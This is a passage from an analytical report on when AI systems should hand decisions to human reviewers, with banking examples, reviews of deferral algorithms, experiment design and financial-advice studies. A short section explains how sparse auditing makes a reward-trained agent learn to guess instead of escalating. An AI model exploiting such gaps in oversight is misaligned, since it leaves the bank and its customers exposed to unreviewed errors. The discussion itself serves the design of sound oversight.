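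A system can also learn to correct a reviewer. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth buying, but subtracting the bias could make them valuable. But the early corrections are poor, so the system may stop buying the forecasts before it has learned to correct them. Their algorithm calculates how much of the early loss could be due to unfinished learning, and keeps buying answers that might still be worthwhile.

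The method's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds if the true outcome becomes known after every round and the allowed corrections and risk estimates fit the data. On four test streams, the method had a lower loss than seven others that used the experts' answers unchanged.

None of these guarantees covers every goal a bank might have. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) aims to learn an accurate deferral rule from few expert answers during training. It argues that regret against a single best policy doesn't capture both goals.

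### Agents that learn from a mentor

Learning by trial and error is unsuitable when one mistake can cause irreparable harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent learns only from the mentor's replies and never observes how risky its own actions were.

To learn from a reply, the agent has to apply it to other cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. They prove that, despite this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

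If the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn, the agent's total added risk and the rate at which it asks for help can both fall towards zero over a long enough run. For example, it might ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in a million. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same basic idea, in which an agent acts in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones.

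A payments agent could follow this approach by paying suppliers like those an officer has already approved and asking about the others. It would fail if a fraudulent invoice closely resembled a genuine one on the features the agent compares. The guarantee measures the agent against its mentor, here the officer, so the agent could also miss any kind of fraud the officer misses.

### Setting the price of asking

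Developers who train an agent by reward have to set a penalty for each handoff. The agent learns to escalate constantly if the handoff penalty is too low, and to guess if it is too high. The table uses a penalty of 1 for an error and none for a correct answer, and assumes a reviewer who is always right. The expected penalty for acting on a file is then 0.03 when the agent has a 97% chance of being right, and 0.40 when it has a 60% chance. The last column shows what the learned behaviour would cost the bank for 60 files of the first kind and 40 of the second, at £20 a review and £400 an error.

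| Price of a handoff | 97% file | 60% file | Real cost of 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Escalate | Escalate | £2,000 |
| 0.05 | Act | Escalate | £1,520 |
| 0.50 | Act | Act | £7,120 |

The right penalty is 0.05, because £20 is 5% of £400. The prompt gave DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model the cost ratio, but an agent trained by reward alone has to infer it from the penalties it receives. Shaikh adds a third penalty, for each further step the first model takes. Raising it strengthens the incentive to escalate early.

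The same calculation shows when a reward for questions teaches an AI to ask. Trinh and colleagues added 0.3 to the reward for a relevant question and deducted 0.1 for an irrelevant one. Leaving aside the reward at the end of the task, a question was therefore worth asking whenever it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Raising the deduction to 0.3 would raise that threshold to 50%.

Their benchmark also discourages asking about everything. It scores an agent by the harmonic mean of the share of its questions that are relevant and the share of gaps it finds. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and finds four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. But the score counts every gap equally, so an agent can't learn from it to ask more readily when more money is at stake.

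Selective labels can distort an agent's incentives when it learns from live work. If the bank audits 5% of automated decisions, it penalises only 5% of the agent's errors. The expected penalty for acting on a file with a 60% chance of being right then falls from 0.40 to 0.02. That is below the 0.05 penalty for a handoff, so the agent learns to guess. Multiplying the penalty for each audited error by 20 restores the right incentive.

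### When the reviewer and the AI both change

A reviewer may start to answer differently because of what the system sends her, and the system may then learn from those changed answers. The methods above mostly assume this doesn't happen.

| Work | Assumption about the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Charusaie and colleagues | A fixed rule describes which cases she gets wrong |
| Gao and colleagues | The people who made the past decisions will also make the future ones |
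| Saketos and colleagues | She is always right |
| Dang and colleagues | Her accuracy can change over time, but not in response to the system's choices |
| Montreuil and colleagues | Asking for her answer changes neither the answer nor the outcome |
| Plaut and colleagues | She follows a fixed policy |
| Tailor and colleagues | She comes from a fixed population of reviewers |
| Trinh and colleagues | A language model that never changes plays her part |

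None of these studies follows a learning system and real reviewers together over time. Their guarantees may therefore fail if handoffs tire an officer, change what she expects to see or lead her to trust the model more.

When both sides adjust, the threshold can swing up and down before it settles. In the earlier example, an officer received 30 files a day at a threshold of 85% and was right on 80% of them. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point removed one file a day and raised her accuracy by half a point. If the bank resets the threshold every month to 5 points below her latest accuracy, the threshold moves from 85% to 75%, then to 80%, 77.5% and 78.75%, and settles at about 78%.

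The threshold settles because each file has only a small effect on her accuracy. If each file changed her accuracy by more than a full point, the threshold would swing further each month. The bank can reduce this risk by making only half of each correction.

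## How to test a handoff design by experiment

A bank can calculate a threshold from old files, but it can only learn how its officers respond to a new threshold or message by trying it on them. The bank first has to choose which effect to measure, because that determines what it assigns at random.

### Choose the effect to measure

| Question | Assign at random | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does the deferral rule improve decisions? | The rule that each officer works under | The message and the mix of incoming files |
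| Does the message help? | The message on each deferred file, or the message each officer receives | The deferral rule |
| How does working with a system that sometimes hands over change people? | Which people work with such a system, and which cases it hands over | The quality of the AI's answers |

To test a rule, the bank should randomise by officer or by week, not by file. If it randomly assigned each file to a threshold of 85% or 75%, every officer would receive a mix of the two queues, and the bank would not learn how either queue affects her accuracy. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) ran a large experiment of this type on advice. People made better decisions when a learned rule chose when to advise them than when the system followed a fixed policy.

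When an experiment compares versions of a message, the deferred cases must be equally hard under each version. Bondi and colleagues made four random allocations of their images to the four messages and gave each participant one of these allocations.

Researchers can test how experiencing a handoff affects people by making the system hand over at random. Wolczynski and colleagues did the equivalent for abstention. They told one group that the AI would advise on every decision and the other that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. In the second group, the AI then withheld advice on two randomly chosen tasks out of four. A real rule would have withheld advice on particular kinds of task, so people might have reacted to those tasks instead of to the missing advice. On the last two tasks, both groups received advice under the same rule, and the researchers measured whether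 people accepted it. The design measures only the combined effect of the explanation and the experience.

Random handoffs can't show how much a good rule would help, because under a good rule the system defers selected cases. In the earlier example, deferring the 40 doubtful applications to officer A raised joint accuracy from 81% to 89%. If the system instead deferred 40 of the 100 applications at random, she would get about 24 clear and 16 doubtful ones, and joint accuracy would be only 83%.

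### Why old answers are not enough

Bondi and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the message shown. Applying a new rule to old files and counting the right decisions misses this effect, because the count uses the answers officers gave at the time. Those answers stay the same whatever message an officer would have seen on her screen, so the method predicts the same accuracy for every message. Using more old files would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

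A replay is still useful for rejecting bad rules and for calculating how accurate officers would have to be on the deferred files. The experiment then has to test whether officers reach that accuracy on files the system has handed to them.

### Whether to ask for an initial answer

Most studies of AI advice use the judge-advisor procedure, in which a person gives an initial answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026). People often rate their confidence each time they answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, people gave an initial answer before seeing the advice.

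The initial answer shows what the person would have done alone. Without it, a researcher who sees an officer agree with the model can't tell whether she followed it or had already reached the same view. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers who know both the person's initial answer and the model's can calculate the best result anyone could get by combining them, and compare people's actual decisions with it.

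Some studies show participants the advice only when it differs from their initial answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) took this approach after a trial with ten students, none of whom changed an answer that the advice confirmed. Leaving out confirming advice saves time, but participants learn that any advice they see disagrees with their answer.

Asking people for an initial answer can itself change their behaviour. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The second group revised only 5% of the provisional diagnoses that differed from the AI's.

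The lower agreement came with both gains and losses in accuracy. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Asking people to answer first therefore protects them from some bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice, and the net effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

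Experiments have had mixed results on whether people make better decisions when they try a problem before getting AI help. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers with ChatGPT, and those who had to try alone first did better than those who had help from the start. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found similar accuracy whether the advice came before or after people's own answers. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker but followed wrong advice more often.

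The bank should therefore ask for an initial answer in the experiment only if its officers will also give one in daily work. Otherwise it can measure the model's influence as Bondi and colleagues did, by comparing how often people agree with the model when they see its prediction and when they don't. That comparison gives an average over many people, so it can't show which of them changed their minds. In a plain deferral, the officer never sees the model's answer, so she needs to answer only once.

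### Whether each person should see every version

In a within-subject design, each person works with every version, while in a between-subject design each person works with only one. The within-subject design needs far fewer people because it compares each person's results across versions, which removes differences in skill between people. Its weakness is that one version can affect how people respond to another. In the time-pressure study, for example, people without a deadline followed wrong advice more often when the advice came first on only some questions than when it came first on all of them.

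A within-subject design suits small changes that officers can easily switch between, such as the wording of a message. It doesn't suit anything that builds up over time, such as the effect of an uneven queue. Pesenti and colleagues gave each participant only one mix of galaxies and drew every group's images from the same two pools, so the groups differed only in the mix.

When groups are small, chance can put more of the skilled people in one group. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore randomised participants separately at each level of self-rated expertise, and Fogliato and colleagues balanced their two groups on years of experience.

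### Define the outcomes

For a deferral, two outcomes matter most:

reviewer accuracy = correct decisions on deferred cases ÷ all deferred cases

joint accuracy = coverage × model's accuracy on the cases it keeps + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

The bank should also record how long each review takes, since the threshold depends on its cost.

Overall accuracy can mislead when one answer is rare. Only 7% of the possible findings in the X-ray study were present, so someone who marked everything absent would have been 93% accurate, compared with 90% to 91% for the radiologists. Researchers should therefore also report accuracy separately for each true answer (here, present or absent).

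If people see advice after an initial answer, three more rates describe how they use it. For a choice between two options, they are:

advice acceptance = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the AI disagrees with the initial answer

correct switching = switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI is right

incorrect switching = switches to wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person is right

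Incorrect switching measures over-reliance, and 100% minus correct switching measures under-reliance. Advice acceptance counts both kinds of switch together, so it can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose officer A decides 100 doubtful files before she sees any advice and gets 80 right. She and the model disagree on 44 files. The model is right on 12 of these, and she is right on the other 32. The bank compares a plain message with a more persuasive one.

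| | Plain message | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Incorrect switching | 8 of 32 (25%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Advice acceptance | 14 of 44 (32%) | 25 of 44 (57%) |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 73% |

Both switching rates rise by 25 points, which corrects only 3 more wrong answers but makes 8 more right answers wrong. For the same reason, Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. They also warn that trust questionnaires don't show whether people rely on an AI at the right times.

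### Work out the sample size

The sample has to be large enough to detect the smallest improvement that would matter. For the bank, an improvement of 5 points in reviewer accuracy saves 5% of £400, or £20 a file, as much as the review costs. To detect a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgements needed in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

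The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To distinguish 65% from 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4675 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 judgements per arm. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

Testing for an interaction, where an effect differs between groups, takes many more judgements. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a message helps experienced officers 5 points more than new ones. It has to estimate the effect in each group and subtract one estimate from the other. Each group has only half the sample, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and the subtraction doubles it again. With two equal groups, the bank therefore needs about four times the total sample, or 11,760 judgements instead of 2,940. Unequal groups need an even larger sample. Wolczynski and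 colleagues compared 115 people who rated their financial skill highly with 340 who didn't, and a split that uneven needs about a third more people than an even one.

These figures assume independent judgements, but one person's results tend to be correlated because some people are better at the task than others. If each person in a between-subject design judges m cases, and the correlation between two of the same person's results is ρ, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, and the bank needs 218 people for the simple comparison. In a within-subject design, differences in skill cancel out because each person sees both messages. If the message has about the same effect on everyone, 70 people are enough, each judging 20 cases with each message.

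A bank with only 20 officers could not run the between-subject version. At that correlation, one officer's files are equivalent to at most 20 independent judgements, however many files the officer decides, so ten officers per arm would provide at most 200 of the 1,470 needed. In a within-subject test, each of the 20 officers would have to decide about 70 files with each message, which is feasible.

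For more complex designs, researchers can simulate data with an assumed effect, analyse each simulated dataset and count how often they detect the effect. Pesenti and colleagues used this method to estimate that 210 participants would give 84% power to detect a small interaction. Wolczynski and colleagues based their sample size on a pilot with 113 people. A pilot tests the procedure well but gives only a rough estimate of the effect. For example, with 100 independent judgements per arm, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between 65% and 60% runs from about −8 to 18 percentage points.

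A message test should measure accuracy on the deferred cases, not joint accuracy. If the system defers one case in ten, a rise from 60% to 65% on those cases lifts joint accuracy by only half a point, say from 95% to 95.5%. Detecting that half-point rise directly would take about 28,400 cases per arm. Measuring only the deferred cases takes 1,470 per arm, which a stream of 14,700 would supply. The bank can then calculate joint accuracy from the formula. This works only if the model decides the other cases in the same way in both arms.

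### Evaluate a live system without randomising

A bank that can't randomise may still be able to learn from its live system. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations. In the simpler one, the bank has stored the answer the model would have given on each deferred file. The average effect of handing over those files is then the officers' accuracy on them minus the model's. For officer A, this is 80% minus 60%, or 20 points. Because the system defers only 40% of files, the gain over the model alone is 8 points across all files.

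The bank can also calculate this effect for separate groups. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral raised accuracy by up to 26 points for male patients, while the effects for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. These results don't support their conclusion that deferral benefited men but not women, because this pattern can arise by chance even when the true effects are equal. Showing that the effects differ requires a test of the interaction between deferral and sex.

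Sometimes the model's answers on the deferred files aren't available, for instance because the system's owner won't share them with an outside auditor. The auditor can then compare files just below and just above the confidence threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 80%, files with 79% and 81% confidence are much alike, but an officer decides the first and the model decides the second. The auditor fits a line to the accuracy of decisions on each side, giving most weight to the files nearest the threshold, and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

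Suppose officers are right on 86% of files just below the bank's 80% threshold, and the model is right on 80% of those just above. Handing a file at the threshold to an officer then adds 6 points of accuracy. At £400 an error, that is worth £24 a file. This is slightly more than the £20 cost of a review, so the bank could raise the threshold a little. By the earlier cost rule, the accuracy gap between officers and the model should be 5 points at the best threshold. Palomba and colleagues point out that the gap should be zero if reviews are free.

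Fogliato and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure how much an AI's advice influenced radiologists. The AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that cut-off and 48% of those just above. Those who answered before seeing the AI's assessment reported 25% and 40%, so the flag affected them less.

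The method assumes that, without the switch from model to officer, accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold. Nobody can prove this, but an analyst can look for signs that it is false. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) reviews such checks. For example, if unusually many files are just above the threshold, staff may have adjusted applications to avoid a review. Applicants' ages shouldn't jump at the threshold, and accuracy shouldn't jump at other confidence levels, where there is no switch. The method failed some of these checks on one of the datasets Palomba and colleagues used, a set of galaxy images, because most of the scores bunched around one value.

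Even a sound estimate applies only at the threshold, so it doesn't show how much officers help on the files where the model is least sure, which may be where they help most. If officers try harder because they know a file is a deferral, the gap includes that extra effort and doesn't show how they would do on an ordinary file. The method also assumes that handing over one file doesn't affect decisions on others, so it can't predict how a longer or more uneven queue would affect an officer. Both methods need the right answer for every case, so the selective labels problem limits them too.

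Near the threshold, a small randomised trial may be better. The bank could assign files with 75% to 85% confidence to an officer or the model by coin toss. If the threshold is roughly right, the trial costs little because the two options cost about the same on those files. The trial also removes the need to assume that files on either side of the threshold are alike.

### Choose participants and fix the plan

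Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Lay participants are cheap enough to supply the thousands of judgements needed to detect an interaction, but they have little at stake and no established routine that a new system could disrupt. Professionals are scarce, so studies that use them can lack statistical power. Fogliato and colleagues estimated before analysing their data that they had only about 60% power to detect a one-point difference in agreement, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The bank could sensibly use lay participants to discard weak designs, then test the best one or two on its own officers.

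The experiment should give participants the same feedback they would get on the job. Neither Pesenti and colleagues nor Wolczynski and colleagues gave any, which suits a test for loan officers better than one for fraud analysts. Participants who learn the outcomes also learn how reliable the AI is, and that alone may change how much they rely on it.

Excluding participants after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people and analysed 455, of whom 213 always received advice and 242 sometimes didn't. The difference in group size may be due to chance. But one of the checks used to exclude people tested whether they had understood their instructions, which differed between the groups, so it could have removed different kinds of people from each. Researchers can reduce this risk by running such checks before assignment and by also reporting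 the result with everyone included.

Preregistration means recording the main outcome, the sample size, the exclusions and the analysis before collecting data. Without it, researchers can test many outcomes and report only the one that looks significant. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests, which would produce about 33 false alarms at that level, so they required a p-value below 0.000075.

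Analyses chosen after seeing the results can still suggest what to test next. In one that they labelled as unplanned, Fogliato and colleagues found that seeing the AI's output first had almost no influence on findings that were critical for the animal's health. Anyone who wants to rely on this result should first repeat the analysis with new radiologists.

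## What experiments in financial advice have found

The results of financial decisions often take years to appear. Someone who chooses a pension fund at 35 may wait thirty years to learn how it did. Even then, the outcome is a poor guide to whether the decision was good, because a sensible loan can still default. People also want different amounts of risk, so two savers with the same information can rightly choose different portfolios. Since mistakes cost money, researchers can't simply give bad advice to people who are investing their own savings.

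Experiments on financial advice therefore have to choose what to compare people's decisions with. Wolczynski and colleagues wrote questions in which some options are clearly better than others. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) used old loans whose outcomes were already known. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) measured each participant's attitude to risk and calculated the best portfolio for that person. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set no right answer and measured how far people moved towards the AI's recommendation. Each method leaves something out. For example, questions with clear answers exclude the doubtful cases that a real system would hand over to a person.

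### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

In their abstention experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues analyzed responses from 455 adults in the United States. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions in about 15 minutes, answering each question once alone and again after a message from the AI. Every question had four or five options, two of them good. In one question, participants chose how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. The good options were a low-cost stock index fund and a mix of stocks, bonds and a little cryptocurrency, and the bad ones included shares of a single technology company.

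The AI recommended only good options. It advised the control group on all eight tasks, while the other group saw "No advice available" on two of tasks 3 to 6. On tasks 7 and 8, the AI gave participants in both groups a recommendation that differed from their own choice.

The researchers expected the effect of abstention on acceptance to depend on how expert people felt. Participants had rated themselves on three statements, such as "I find it easy to understand financial information". The 115 with the highest scores count as experts here.

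| | Always advised | Sometimes not advised |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who accepted advice on tasks 7–8 | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted advice on tasks 7–8 | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental effort reported by experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental effort reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Acceptance rose by 15.1 points among experts and fell by 5.3 points among non-experts. The difference between these effects is statistically significant (p = 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as initial confidence, and p = 0.027 without adjustment). Each effect is less certain on its own. The fall among non-experts is not significant, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 3. The published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the unadjusted rise among experts.

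Overall acceptance was 64% in both groups, so a bank that tried this on a mixed set of users and looked only at the average would have seen no effect.

The result also depends on the cut-off for counting someone as an expert. The difference between experts and others grew when the researchers raised the cut-off, and was no longer significant when they lowered it so that 38% of participants counted as experts. The effect seems limited to people who are very sure of themselves, rather than everyone with above-average confidence.

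### Effort, decline and accuracy

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of comparing advice with one's own judgement. Experts who sometimes received no advice reported about 20% less effort than experts who always received it, while non-experts reported no difference. People who reported more effort accepted less advice.

Lower effort explains only a small part of the effect. By the researchers' estimate, it raised acceptance among experts by 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 6.2, out of a total rise of 15. They found almost no remaining effect of abstention after allowing for effort, but they modeled any remaining effect as the same for experts and everyone else. Since acceptance rose among experts and fell among everyone else, a single estimate for both groups would be near zero even if effort mattered little. Participants also rated their effort after the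 last task, so those who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered it as less tiring.

Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance before the first withheld recommendation was 60.6% in the abstention group and 56.7% at the same stage in the control group. Afterwards, it rose to 67.2% in the abstention group and fell to 41.4% in the control group. The researchers conclude that abstention prevented a decline rather than making experts keener on advice. This analysis rests on only 182 decisions, and the decline in the control group falls just short of significance (p = 0.082). Some of that decline may also come from the last two tasks, which used different questions on which people gave fewer good first answers. The change in questions can't explain the gap between the groups, because both answered questions from the same set.

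Accepting more advice is useful only if decisions improve. The table shows how often people's final choice was one of the two good options.

| | Always advised | Sometimes not advised |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, tasks 3–6 | 85% | 82% |
| Experts, tasks 7–8 | 78% | 87% |
| Others, tasks 3–6 | 93% | 84% |
| Others, tasks 7–8 | 90% | 85% |

On the last two tasks, experts in the abstention group did 9 points better than experts in the control group. Much of that lead existed before they saw any advice, since 71% of their first answers were good, compared with 65% in the control group. In an exploratory analysis that adjusts for first answers, abstention still helped experts' accuracy more than other people's (p = 0.036).

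Withholding advice hurt performance in tasks 3 to 6. Over all eight tasks, experts chose about equally well in both groups, while non-experts did about 5 points worse with the AI that sometimes abstained. The loss should be smaller with a real system, because it would mainly withhold advice that was likely to be wrong.

### Other explanations for the abstention result

On the two tasks where the AI gave the abstention group no advice, it always recommended a different option to the control group, even if a participant's choice was already good. On the other tasks before the last two, it confirmed good choices. The AI therefore disagreed with control participants an average of 3.05 times in the first six tasks, compared with 1.02 times in the abstention group. A confident person who has twice been advised to change a sound answer has some reason to stop listening, so the experiment may have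 measured the harm of needless contradiction as well as the benefit of less advice.

The researchers tested this explanation and found no support for it. Among the 55 experts in the control group, those who faced more disagreements did not accept less advice later. But everyone in that group faced the two planned disagreements, and the number varied only with their own wrong answers, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without the planned ones. A cleaner control group would have had its good choices confirmed on those two tasks as well.

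Acceptance is also an odd measure of success here, because 62% of first answers on tasks 7 and 8 were already good. In those cases, accepting the advice meant swapping one good option for another. A loan officer who did the same would spend time without improving the decision. Acceptance among experts rose more when their first answer was wrong, which is encouraging, but even that rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

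The instructions may also have contributed. The abstention group read that any advice it received reflected "high-confidence, high-value input", while the control group read no such claim. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention, which suggests that the instructions alone had little effect. But that comparison is too small to be conclusive, because its interval includes differences of more than 20 points in either direction.

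In this study, "expertise" means confidence. The researchers also measured how often people's own answers were good, but this did not predict who responded well to abstention. They argue that the result should carry over to professionals, who tend to be both confident and competent. But professionals also have routines, colleagues and a duty to the customer, which online participants lack.

Finally, the experiment tested abstention rather than deferral, so nobody took over the cases on which the AI gave no advice. The result doesn't show how an officer would judge a queue of files that a model had left undecided.

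### When a banker has the final say

Yang and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans. It predicted whether a borrower would default from seven facts about the loan, including the borrower's income and occupation, and was right 73% of the time. It advised investing when that had a higher expected payoff than keeping the money.

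In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They had the final say on the advice, and the researchers paid them for correct recommendations. The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's on 58.5% of loans before they saw the rating and on 70.4% afterwards.

On average, the bankers' final advice was 3 points less accurate than the AI's. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), and the researchers conclude that giving humans the final say did not compromise quality. However, the test is weak because it included so few bankers. The published figures imply a confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, so they are stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a modest loss.

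In the second stage, the researchers approached customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. For each of ten loans, customers received €100 and chose whether to invest it, once before advice and once after. A lottery determined who was paid according to one of their decisions. The 45 customers in the first group received advice from the AI. The 42 in the second received the bankers' version of the advice and were told that a banker had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The 43 in the third received the same advice but were told only about the banker.

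The table shows how the source affected the share of final decisions that followed the advice.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Banker with AI, against AI alone: all loans | +15.5 |
| The same, riskier loans | +21.3 |
| The same, less risky loans | +9.4 (not significant) |
| The same, only the four loans with identical advice | +13.6 |
| Banker with AI, against the same advice credited to the banker alone | −5.4 (not significant) |

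Customers followed advice more when a banker had the final say. The effect appeared larger for riskier loans, but the intervals for riskier and less risky loans overlap widely, so the evidence that risk matters is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no clear difference, although customers should have followed the combined advice more than the banker's alone if they valued having two different kinds of judgement.

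One weakness is that the descriptions of the advisers differed in more than the banker's presence. Customers in the second and third groups read that the banker's pay depended on giving advice in their interest, while the first group read nothing similar. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in which both sources had the same or nearly the same advice, stated accuracy (70%) and description length. Among the 87 participants analysed, the banker's involvement still raised agreement with the advice, but by 7.1 points, about half the effect found at the bank.

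The online participants did not think bankers were better at this task. They estimated a banker's accuracy at below 70%, and their accuracy estimates for the different advisers did not explain whose advice they followed. But those who were unsure of their own decisions said they felt more secure relying on the banker with the AI, and this feeling was linked to following the advice. People may therefore follow an adviser more closely because a human is involved, even when they don't expect the advice to be better.

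### Whether customers were better off

Yang and colleagues report that payoffs after advice were 44.92% higher with the banker and the AI than with the AI alone. The difference in money can't have been 45%, because a customer who made the right decision on all ten loans would have averaged about €142 per loan, and the average after advice across all three groups was €111.

The percentage comes from a model of the logarithm of the payoff. On this scale, avoiding a loan that loses the whole €100 counts more than five times as much as choosing the best loan on offer, which turned €100 into €231. The reported effect would appear if customers in the second group avoided a total loss on about 8 more decisions in every 100 and nothing else changed, which would be worth about €8 per loan. A cautious customer may well care more about avoiding total losses than about a higher average payoff, but avoiding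 them is a different benefit from the one readers would infer from the headline figure.

The advice was not very profitable on these ten loans. Both versions were right on seven of them, and both rejected the loan that paid the most. The published loan details are enough to calculate what different customers would have earned.

| Decisions | Average payoff per loan |
|---|---|
| Never invest | €100 |
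| Follow the AI exactly | €107 |
| Follow the bankers' version exactly | €111 |
| Invest in every loan | €112 |
| Customers' actual decisions before advice | €115 |
| Customers' actual decisions after advice | €111 |

Across the three groups, the average payoff fell by about €4 after customers received advice. Ten loans are too few to judge an adviser, since one different outcome would change the order of this table. They are also too few to support the claim that greater reliance made customers richer. The bankers' version recommended a loan that paid €210 where the AI recommended one that paid €173, so luck in those two loans also affected the payoff from following each adviser.

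### A final say is not an escalation

The bankers in this study reviewed every loan, not only those where the AI's confidence was low. The experiment shows that customers respond to a human having the final say, but it did not test whether they would respond the same way if bankers reviewed only some of the loans.

Selective escalation could change how customers read the rest of the advice. Suppose a customer gets ten recommendations and learns that a banker has reviewed three of them. She might trust those three more, as the customers at the savings bank did. She might also assume the other seven are safe because the AI did not escalate them, or neglected because nobody reviewed them. In the abstention experiment, a missing message on one task seems to have changed how some people treated advice on the next, which gives some reason to expect such side effects.

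When a bank advises customers instead of deciding on its own behalf, it has to measure both the quality of the advice and whether customers follow it. A deferral rule can improve the banker's decisions without making customers more likely to act on them. A reassuring banker can also make customers more likely to follow advice that she has made slightly worse.

### How far people follow advice

People allocating a pension can follow advice in part, which a yes-or-no measure of acceptance doesn't capture. Choi and colleagues asked 400 employed South Koreans, all in workplace pension plans whose members bear the investment risk, to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Their bonus depended on a computer simulation of their retirement wealth, so both risk and return affected what they earned.

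Half the participants saw an aggressive recommendation that put 30% in the product with the highest risk grade and the second-highest volatility on the menu. The other half saw a cautious one that put 5% in it. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations (95% interval, 30% to 43%). As a result, those who saw the aggressive advice took more risk and had a higher expected return. The researchers found no detectable difference in expected return per unit of risk.

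This average combines people who ignored the advice with people who partly followed it. About 81% changed their portfolio. Of these, 95% moved in the recommended direction, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. A yes-or-no measure would not capture partial changes like these, or like an officer moving a loan limit halfway towards a model's figure.

Overconfidence played some part. After the task, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's. The researchers calculated that this was true of only 3%. People with this mistaken belief changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the recommendation. Since they gave their view after deciding, some may have been justifying their choice.

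A short written rationale made no detectable difference. The share of the recommendation that passed through was 41% with a rationale and 32% without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This fits the weak evidence from earlier studies on the effect of giving reasons, although each rationale here covered a whole portfolio in one paragraph and did not address the participant's own choices.

The study's results also give a reason for an AI adviser to abstain or escalate. To create each recommendation, the researchers asked a language model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer. That answer came up 32 times for the aggressive portfolio, produced by GPT-4 Turbo, and 16 times for the cautious one, produced by GPT-4o. Exact agreement on eleven percentages is a strict standard, and both models are now old. Still, a customer who asked the same question twice could have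 received two different portfolios, and a single confident answer would have hidden this from her. Much of the uncertainty was about how much risk she wanted, which she could have told the adviser.

### Advice that takes effect unless the person objects

Lambrecht and colleagues compared advice with a stronger form of automation. They invited 1,000 people in Britain to the first part of an experiment that measured attitudes to risk. Nearly 80% of those invited to continue then managed an experimental portfolio for ten weeks, starting with £50. One group invested alone. Another received recommendations from a robo-adviser, an algorithm that suggests portfolios suited to the investor's attitude to risk. For a third group, the algorithm carried out its recommendation each week unless the investor overruled it.

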